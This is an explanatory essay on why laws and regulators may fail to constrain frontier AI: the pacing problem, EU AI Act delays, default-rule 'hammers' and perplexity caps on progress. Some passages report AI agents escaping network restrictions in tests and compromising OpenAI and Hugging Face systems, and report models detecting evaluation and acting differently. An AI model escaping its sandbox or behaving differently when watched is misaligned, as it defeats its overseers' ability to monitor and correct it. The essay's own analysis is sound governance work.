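# Why Institutions May Fail to Constrain Advanced AI

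## What an institution needs in order to constrain a technology

Societies usually limit what people do with a dangerous technology through institutions, which are lasting bodies or sets of rules that can bind others. Examples include laws, regulators, courts, treaties and company boards. The number of institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) has grown quickly. The European Union has an AI Act, for example, and California requires developers to report serious incidents. Principles and voluntary commitments are far more numerous than such laws, but they bind nobody. Researchers, officials and developers disagree about whether the binding rules can constrain the most powerful companies and governments. They disagree most about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build on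 them. Some sceptics argue that institutions will fail to constrain frontier AI for reasons that better officials could not fix.

An institution constrains an AI developer or user when it makes them act differently than they otherwise would. A law that requires a company to publish a report it was going to publish anyway does not constrain it. An institution can also constrain without using its strongest powers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how bank supervisors have powers ranging from sending a letter to withdrawing a licence, and use the milder ones far more often. A bank corrects its books after a letter because it expects an order to follow if it does not. The number of fines or bans is therefore a poor measure of constraint, since a low number can mean that everyone complies or that nobody enforces the rules.

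### Structural failure and other failures

A reason for failure is structural if the failure would still occur with able and honest people in every post, because the reason lies in officials' incentives, their powers or the time they have. Bad luck and laziness are not structural reasons. An inspector who opens nine sound crates and happens to skip the rotten tenth will probably do better next week, and a lazy inspector can be replaced.

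A structural obstacle to oversight is not necessarily permanent, though writing on AI often treats it that way. Uzbek banking is a clearer example than most, and Khodjaev (2026) describes it from experience in *The Correction Window*. Oybek Khodjaev is a former bank treasurer and deputy regional governor in Uzbekistan who now writes on AI governance. Until September 2003, every branch of a large Uzbek bank kept its own account at the central bank, so a bank could file consolidated reports that showed adequate funds while some of its branches had almost nothing to pay with. Twelve years of better reporting did not fix this. Moving each bank to a single account did, and by May 2004 the central bank could see the whole system's balances in real time.

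Lack of will is harder to classify. It is structural when the office would give any holder the same reason to hesitate. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concern for years, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. It never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. That looks like a lack of will, though FINMA said afterwards that its tools also needed strengthening. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay that Just Security published while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argues that the companies and states with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those with the most interest have little leverage. If that is right, the reluctance is structural, and replacing a minister will not help much.

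### Five conditions, and a new drug

A working constraint needs five things.

1. Someone must notice the problem.
2. Someone must decide what to do while the decision can still change the outcome.
3. Whoever decides must have authority over the actor responsible.
4. Someone must be able to check whether that actor complies.
5. Refusal must carry a cost that the actor cannot ignore.

An institution needs all five, so strength in four does not make up for lacking the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues arrive at a similar list by looking at people instead of institutions. They argue that control exists only where identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time, and must answer for it if they fail to. They also separate institutional control from technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor or shut down the system. Legal power to shut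 down a system is useless if the shutdown mechanism does not work.

The approval of new medicines in the United States meets all five conditions reasonably well. Before a company can sell a drug, it must put it through document review, laboratory analysis, preclinical studies and several stages of clinical trials, which provide several chances to detect a harmful effect. The process takes years, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt it at each stage. The regulator can afford to be slow because the drug stays off the market until officials decide. The FDA has explicit power to keep a product from the market until an independent evaluation is complete, which Khodjaev calls "halt authority". Compliance is fairly easy to check, since a medicine on open sale either has an approval or lacks one. A company that refuses to comply loses access to the entire American market, a loss no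 drug company can disregard.

The US drug approval system became famous because of thalidomide, which caused severe and irreversible harm across dozens of countries in the 1950s and 1960s. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug for the American market because the safety data were insufficient. Her judgement mattered, but without the power to refuse approval, she could only have reported her doubts.

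Khodjaev grants that patients die while effective treatments wait for approval. The stronger checks also came only after disasters, as stress tests for banks came after the crash of 2008. On this account, such late repairs were possible because of an open "correction window", the time between when people with authority can see that a system is failing and when the consequences become irreversible. Drugs, banks and nuclear programmes all developed slowly enough for governments to build the missing safeguards within that window.

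### Where frontier AI differs

Authority is the most obvious gap. In June 2026 the US president signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before first releasing it to selected "trusted partners". Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. A month later the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that California's law, SB 53, covers incident reporting but leaves the decision to deploy with the company.

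Smaller powers have mostly built the capacity to examine AI without the power to enforce rules on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 144 bodies with some role in governing AI. Only nine of the 144 are dedicated AI regulators, and four in five existed before they were given an AI mandate. None of the AI safety or evaluation institutes among them has enforcement powers.

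Europe has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Khodjaev's March 2026 statement that no regulator anywhere could prevent the deployment of a frontier model is therefore out of date. But unlike a drug maker, an AI company does not need approval before it releases a product. When the law allows a release unless someone objects, delay benefits the developer, and frontier models go from training to wide use in months.

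Harm from AI can also be hard to notice because it may occur before there is any product. Between May and July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got past network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July. This delay occurred even though OpenAI had full access to its own logs. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did report the events to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator learned of them, but only afterwards. A control at the point of sale would have done nothing here, but controls could apply earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose stops on large training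 runs and on letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

Checking is also weaker, because outside access to models depends largely on the developers' cooperation. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models count as frontier models and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside has the position or the expertise to catch a mistake. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September, so the public could not look for mistakes either. Unlike a drug in a trial, current models can often detect that they are being evaluated, with high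 accuracy according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and may behave differently when they do.

A regulator can order a drug off the shelves, but no one can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once a developer has published them.

Some AI is already subject to drug-style control. By May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that argues for a similar regime for frontier models. A reviewer can test each of those devices against its stated medical purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against.

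Not every gap in this comparison is structural. The United States has no licensing because an administration decided against it, and another could decide otherwise. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called for such a process in October. A sceptic who treats the missing authority as a structural reason has to explain why successive governments would make the same choice. Model weights that cannot be recalled and models that recognise when they are being tested are better candidates, because they would be problems even for a regulator with every power it could ask for.

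### Three families of argument

The explanations on offer fall into three families, which attack different conditions on the list.

In one family of failures, a state, or sometimes a firm, overrides the limit and no one above it can object. The institution may notice everything and decide promptly, but it lacks authority over that actor. Khodjaev's example in *The Pattern Closes* (2026) is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk while continuing for a time to use its models. A firm can use gentler means. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a laboratory bound only by a contract can respond to a costly stop by withdrawing, restructuring or moving the work abroad.

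The arguments about mismatch are that rules change more slowly than the technology (the "pacing problem") and that regulators can reach only part of what they need to. Both bear on noticing, deciding in time and checking. In an interview with World Geostrategic Insights, Khodjaev says regulators struggle to combine understanding, speed and legitimacy. Companies hold most of the knowledge needed to judge a frontier model, so a regulator that draws on it becomes dependent on them, and one that rushes consultation risks legal challenge. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) goes further, arguing that theories of governance have always assumed that governors and governed have roughly similar intelligence. Drug regulation doesn't test that assumption, because reviewers know less about a compound than its maker does but don't have to govern something more intelligent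 than themselves.

The last family is technological determinism, the view that technology largely fixes how society develops. Unlike the others, it implies that even an institution that met all five conditions would change little that matters.

Other writers divide the subject differently. Mathias Risse argues that China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two of three necessary things: technological power, governance and a commitment to rights. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) examines proposals one by one and finds that each leaves an obstacle in place, such as the lack of any global authority to enforce a treaty. Most of these obstacles fit fairly easily into the three families.

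### Khodjaev's claim that the limits multiply

Khodjaev's series of twelve essays, *Beyond Control*, published between February and May 2026, combines the three families into one thesis. It calls the limits sovereign override, material predetermination and institutional mismatch. The essay on sovereign override argues that enforcement goes only as far as a state allows once that state treats AI as part of its strategic autonomy. The essay on infrastructure makes a narrower claim than determinism usually does. It locates power over AI in chips, data centres and energy, and concludes that for most countries sovereignty over AI is a legal fiction. Institutional mismatch, introduced in the opening essay, means that oversight bodies lack the capacity to oversee what they formally control. In the abstract of the closing synthesis, Khodjaev (2026) says that all this can happen even when regulators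 are competent and developers are honest. The three limits act at once, and their interaction is "multiplicative rather than additive", so the capacity to correct collapses below a workable threshold instead of declining gradually.

Suppose, for illustration, that each limit alone halves an institution's capacity to correct a developer. If the limits multiply, all three together leave 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one eighth of that capacity. If correction needs a capacity of at least 0.2, the institution can still correct the developer under one limit (0.5) or two (0.25), but not under all three.

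The result in that example depends largely on the threshold. Multiplication alone is not especially harsh, because a product of positive fractions never reaches zero, whereas subtracting three losses of one half would give a negative number. Khodjaev's argument is stronger when multiplication is compared with averaging, which lets strength in one place compensate for weakness in another. A regulator that scores 0.9 for staff, 0.9 for speed and 0 for authority has an average of 0.6 and a product of 0, and the product is the better description. The five necessary conditions follow the same logic, and to that extent the thesis is plausible.

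The abstracts state that the limits multiply, but they give no scale for corrective capacity and no value for the threshold. Multiplying also assumes that the limits are separate. If one cause, such as rivalry between states, both drives governments to override limits and keeps their regulators weak, counting it twice exaggerates the damage. The synthesis also omits a hopeful implication of the arithmetic. Removing any one of the three limits in the example doubles capacity to 0.25, back above the threshold, which is a reason to work on whichever limit is easiest to fix. Khodjaev instead proposes to stop asking how to build better governance and to ask what constraint remains.

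A second abstract by Khodjaev (2026) describes the "governance residual" that remains: insurers with money at stake, courts that compel disclosure, agencies that govern neighbouring infrastructure, and states that manage their own dependence. Courts and agencies are institutions, so capacity has presumably not fallen to zero, and Khodjaev denies arguing that governance is impossible in the interview with World Geostrategic Insights. Khodjaev's date for the collapse also shifts. At the end of March, Khodjaev was still asking whether the correction window would stay open long enough, but by May described it as closed. The Commission's new powers over frontier models took effect three months later.

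## Rules that change more slowly than the technology

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and general-purpose models went from a specialist subject to everyday products. This lag between the technology and the rules is an example of the pacing problem.

The American law professor Gary Marchant set out the standard version of the problem in 2011, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He attributed the gap partly to the speed of technology, with its "successive waves of technical change" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem*, 2023), and partly to the law. Lawmakers write statutes around existing technology, and the wording stays the same while the technology changes. Legislatures, agencies and courts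 had also become slower at revising old wording, so the gap would have widened even if technology had kept a steady pace.

Rules change more slowly than the technology for structural reasons. A parliament has to hear the people a law will bind, and a court has to wait for somebody to bring a case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace of AI development.

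### Too early, then too late

Faster lawmaking would not be enough on its own, because lawmakers may still not know what rules to write. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this point in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in its life, a technology is easy to redirect, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", because people have arranged their work, investments and habits around the technology.

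Collingridge's example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance that the commission could do something about. Nobody could then have justified restricting cars because of the congestion and pollution they would cause decades later. By the time those problems appeared, whole cities depended on cars.

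Even a parliament that could pass a law in a week would face the Collingridge dilemma, because it would have to act either early, when it knew too little about the technology, or later, when the technology was too hard to change. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and recommended policies and technologies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, the speed of AI matters less than how hard it is to undo. A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but nobody can recall model weights after publication.

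The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers in January 2025, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI used the same term in July 2026. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a risk may arrive before society has prepared for it. Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly, because a developer may replace a model before a careful study of it appears.

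Collingridge's dilemma concerns how a technology becomes harder to control as people come to depend on it, while the evidence dilemma can arise even if control stays easy. The evidence dilemma is also easier to relieve. A law that requires developers to test their models and report incidents imposes little burden if the danger proves imaginary, and it produces evidence that later legislators will want.

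### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and attached duties to "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Verfassungsblog notes that the draft did not define general-purpose AI and did not anticipate large language models such as ChatGPT. These models are hard to classify this way because they have no single intended use. The same model can write a poem, a legal brief or a computer virus. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in about two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook.

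The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament therefore had to add rules for general-purpose models while they negotiated. They still disagreed about these rules in the last weeks of negotiations, in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of it did not yet apply. The first bans took effect in February 2025. The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

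The high-risk duties, the core of the original draft, were due to apply in August 2026 but were postponed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, five weeks before the old deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release says the postponement is meant to prevent legal uncertainty. The law delayed duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and duties for AI that serves as a safety component in products by a year, to August 2028.

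In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) complains that the EU only gave itself more time when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Raposo thinks those duties are too demanding, so the complaint is not that they should have applied sooner. Postponing the duties does not fix what is wrong with them, and it delays any protection they would give the public.

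The Omnibus complicates the case for the pacing problem. EU legislators passed it in about seven months, which is fast for a parliament, but it delayed their own rules while tightening some others. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the law bans AI systems that produce nude images of real people, starting in December 2026, and cuts the grace period for labelling AI-generated content from six months to three. Legislators can evidently act within months when a harm is visible and specific. Writing standards for every hiring tool and credit model in Europe takes longer, even when the law itself passes quickly.

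If some measure of a technology doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a delay of *t* months. The period from the proposal to entry into force was a little over 39 months. In that time, the measure would grow about 90-fold (2^6.5) if it doubled every six months, or about 9.5-fold (2^3.25) if it doubled every 12 months.

| From the April 2021 proposal to | Months | Growth, doubling every 12 months | Growth, doubling every 6 months |
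|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force (August 2024) | 39 | 9.5-fold | 90-fold |
| Enforcement for general-purpose models (August 2026) | 63 | 38-fold | about 1,450-fold |
| Duties for standalone high-risk systems (December 2027) | 79 | 96-fold | about 9,200-fold |

The six-month figure is based on *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022), which found that the computation used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since around 2010. Halving the doubling time squares the growth over the same period, so 9.5-fold growth becomes about 90-fold, and a legislative delay that was tolerable at one pace can be far too long at twice that pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation.

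### Why more capable does not mean equally more harmful

None of the numbers in the table measures harm. A model trained with 90 times the computation is not 90 times as dangerous, or even 90 times as good at any particular task. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what systems it can reach, whether the safeguards work and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Some of these factors improve as models do, since a model that finds security holes for an attacker can also find them for the people who patch software.

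Harm could also stay near zero for years while capability grows, and then jump. An institution that waits for observed harm would do badly in that case. When OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei acknowledges. But he fears that more capable agents with the same flaws could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was arguing for a policy when he made this forecast.

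Some rules become outdated faster than others. A ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour means the same thing however large the models become, whereas a rule that applies above a certain amount of training computation changes its meaning every year. Legislators therefore have some control over how severe the pacing problem is, because a rule lasts longer the more it refers to effects on people and the less it refers to current engineering methods.

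### Old law, and the case for waiting

Some scholars think the pacing problem is overstated because much existing law already refers to effects. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level alone, on top of consumer protection, product recalls and a body of discrimination cases. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) makes the same argument about the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. Defamation liability depends on whether someone culpably released a damaging falsehood, whether or not a person typed the words. When an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask the usual questions about defective design and missing warnings.

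The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the standard answer that existing law provides some protection but not enough. Its example is a job applicant rejected by an AI system. Discrimination law applies, but if nobody can find out why the system rejected the applicant, the applicant may be unable to prove discrimination. Dickinson and Frazier reply that courts have dealt with inscrutable machines before and have ways to ease the burden of proof, such as *res ipsa loquitur*, under which an accident can itself be evidence of negligence.

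That reply is fair for ordinary accidents, but it works less well for the largest risks, because a lawsuit comes after the injury and only helps if the defendant can pay. Dickinson and Frazier accept that truly novel, systemic risks may need targeted, temporary statutes. Such risks are most likely in frontier AI, so they disagree with the sceptics less than it first appears.

They also defend slow lawmaking, because statutes are hard to remove once companies have organised themselves around them, and a mistake in a hasty law can outlast the technology it was written for. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and put flame retardants, whose harm to health emerged only later, in homes across the country. For AI, their example is the use of training computation as a proxy for risk, where a threshold meant for a few very large models soon covers many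 ordinary ones. Bills such as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used this proxy.

The AI Act offers some support for this view. If the EU had rushed the 2021 draft into law, the statute would not have mentioned general-purpose models, and the EU would have needed another one almost at once. The slow negotiation gave legislators time to repair the omission. But how hard a statute is to change depends partly on how it is written. The finished Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above a certain computation threshold, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new act of Parliament.

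Rinehart explains the argument for waiting with an idea from finance. A company that could build a factory now or next year holds a "real option", the right but not the obligation to invest, which is valuable because the company will know more next year. A regulator who waits has the same kind of option. Suppose a rule costs society 10 units, and a technology has a 40% chance of proving dangerous, in which case the rule prevents 30 units of harm. Passing the rule now is worth 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2 on average. If waiting a year would show whether the technology was dangerous, legislators could pass the rule only if it was needed, though some of the harm would already have happened. If the late rule still prevented 25 units, waiting would be worth 0.4 × (25 − 10) = 6, more than acting now. If it prevented only 12, waiting would be worth 0.4 × (12 − 10) = 0.8, and acting now would be better.

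The break-even point in this example is 15, half of the original harm. Waiting is sensible when harm builds slowly and a later rule can still stop most of it, but not when the harm comes quickly or cannot be undone. This is Collingridge's dilemma again. Regulators must also learn something while they wait. Rinehart writes that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention, but detecting a disaster helps little unless someone can still stop it, and OpenAI needed about two months to understand what its own agents had done.

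### Adoption as a brake

A different reply is that society changes more slowly than AI improves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For example, a hospital that wants an AI system to help with diagnosis has to buy it, test it on its own patients, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. A better model shortens few of those steps. If most harm comes through use, regulators have roughly as long to act as adoption takes.

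They also point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and its performance on open-ended ones. Hiring, policing and much of medicine are open-ended, and the AI Act's high-risk rules cover these areas. If these areas adopt AI slowly, delaying the rules until December 2027 may do less damage than the table above suggests. The EU kept the August 2026 date for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, where delay is probably more dangerous.

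Some groups adopt AI too quickly for slow adoption to offer any protection. Individuals took up ChatGPT within weeks because they didn't need approval from a procurement department, and an attacker with a model doesn't need it either. AI companies are the fastest adopters. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

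Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, though they do not assume that it ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience to AI as the most neglected defence, so their argument is not a case for governments to relax. It is persuasive about hospitals and hiring departments but much less reassuring about what happens inside a frontier developer.

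### How fast should adoption be?

Even if adoption is naturally slow, it may still be too fast. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this possibility in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology can cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some cannot switch back.

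People in this economy learn about the technology's risk over time. Suppose they start with a 50% belief that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that a dangerous technology causes no disaster for five years is 0.8^5, or about 33%, while a safe one never causes a disaster. After five years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous has fallen to 0.33 / (0.33 + 1), or about 25%. As this probability falls, it makes sense to adopt the technology more widely.

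Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage can start early, and riskier ones should wait. Their most surprising result is that faster growth in the technology's productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the potential damage is large and rises in proportion to that productivity.

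The reason is that some sectors cannot switch back. Adopting a year earlier gains them one year of extra output, but if the technology proves harmful, they bear losses every year afterwards, and those losses grow as the technology does. A stream of losses that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate *g* has a present value of 1/(*r* − *g*), where *r* is the discount rate. If *r* is 5%, the present value is about 33 when *g* is 2% and 100 when *g* is 4%. Doubling the growth rate therefore triples the possible loss but barely changes the gain from adopting a year earlier.

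In the model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. A single tax or rule for all sectors helps but is usually not enough, because it is too strict for harmless uses and too lenient for dangerous ones. The model supports sector-specific rules like the AI Act's high-risk list, but the Omnibus postponed the duties attached to that list. By this reasoning, the postponement does more harm than the adoption argument implies, because firms will not voluntarily wait as long as they should.

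The paradoxical result that faster growth is a reason for delay depends on the assumption that the worst possible disaster gets bigger as the technology becomes more productive. It also depends on people being able to learn about the risks from years without a disaster. If a technology's dangers only become apparent in wide use, people would learn very little from a decade of caution. The model deals with sectors that use a technology, so it is not much help with accidents during a developer's own training runs.

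### Making law faster

Verfassungsblog observed in 2023 that there are two ways to deal with a pacing problem: speeding up oversight and slowing down the technology. In the arithmetic above, the two are interchangeable because growth during a delay depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. Passing a law in 19.5 months instead of 39 would cut 90-fold growth to about 9.5-fold, and so would halving the speed at which the technology develops. Doing both would cut it to about threefold.

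Karen Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, proposes to speed up American law by changing what happens when officials miss a deadline. Normally nothing happens, and the industry carries on as before. Kornbluh wants Congress to write specific duties into statute, set firm deadlines for the agency that fills in the details, and add default rules that take effect automatically if the agency is late.

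In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for each type of hazardous waste by fixed dates. The statute banned all land disposal of any waste that still had no standard at the last deadline, in May 1990. Lawyers called these clauses "hammers". They gave companies with waste to bury a reason to want the agency to finish its work. The agency issued its last main set of standards in the month of the deadline.

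A hammer provision for AI could bar the release of any model above a certain hazard level until standards for that level existed. Kornbluh reports that a framework from Senator Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to define such levels and the safeguards for each. The hammer's default rule would need to be stricter than the rule the agency is likely to write, because a milder default would give the industry a reason to slow the agency down.

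The AI Act shows how a hammer, or automatic default rule, can fail. Its high-risk duties were also set by statute to apply automatically in August 2026, whether or not the technical standards were ready. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the date. Any parliament that can pass a default rule can also suspend it, and the pressure to do so is greatest just before the rule takes effect. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Congress could have postponed its rule in 1990 and did not, but a default rule only works if companies believe it will take effect.

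Dickinson and Frazier would see specific duties on short deadlines as especially likely to produce bad law that lasts. The devices they prefer, sunset and sunrise clauses, would partly meet that objection. A sunset clause makes a statute expire unless legislators renew it, so a hasty rule need not outlive its usefulness. A sunrise clause delays a statute until a condition is met, for example that the agency has the expertise to enforce it. Sunset clauses fit Kornbluh's scheme well, but sunrise clauses fit it badly because opponents of a law could delay it by keeping the agency unready. That is a real danger for an agency as small as the American AI testing centre, which according to Kornbluh has about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the FDA spends on overseeing drugs.

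The EU has relied more on delegation, which lets the Commission adjust parts of a law without repeating the full legislative procedure. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to let the Commission add entire new areas to the high-risk list, but the final AI Act lets it add only new uses within existing areas. Verfassungsblog acknowledges that wide delegation reduces democratic legitimacy somewhat, though Parliament and the Council can still block a change or withdraw the power.

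All these devices shorten the delay, but none of them helps officials decide what the rules should say. An agency that has to define hazard levels within six months will have to rely on the evidence it can gather in that time.

### Slowing the technology

Slower development would also improve the evidence, since researchers could study one generation of models before the next arrives. For years, few people in the industry took the idea seriously. An open letter in March 2023 called for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei still thinks a moratorium made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By September 2026, he had come to think that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend.

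Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned parts of this plan into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

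Voluntary steps to slow AI development have been small so far. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is less than half of the 63 months between the AI Act's proposal and the first enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models, so a delay of that length would not be enough for a legislature that worked at that speed.

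Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a related proposal on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Setting such a limit requires a number, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

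A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08, and its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to go below a given perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone.

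Perplexity has an advantage over the computation thresholds that Dickinson and Frazier criticise because it captures improvements in how efficiently developers use their computers, which those thresholds miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity much better than computation alone for this reason.

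Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to collaborate. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage, which trains models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A cap on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

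Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure this leak in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large gain. In the table, that would move the world from the six-month column to the twelve-month column.

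Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would spot that trick easily, but there are probably subtler ones. They also worry about what they call an overhang. While the cap holds, researchers keep discovering better training methods that they aren't allowed to use, and if the cap lifts or someone breaks it, progress could jump back towards its old trend.

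Larsen and colleagues still support the cap. A delay followed by a jump leaves more time for safety work than no delay, unless the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time did good. They would prefer to limit research into better pretraining methods as well, which would reduce the overhang but require policing what researchers investigate. That seems much harder than enforcing a numerical cap.

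The proposals also leave open who would enforce the limit. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not name an adjudicator. Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the Altman and Brockman plan as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

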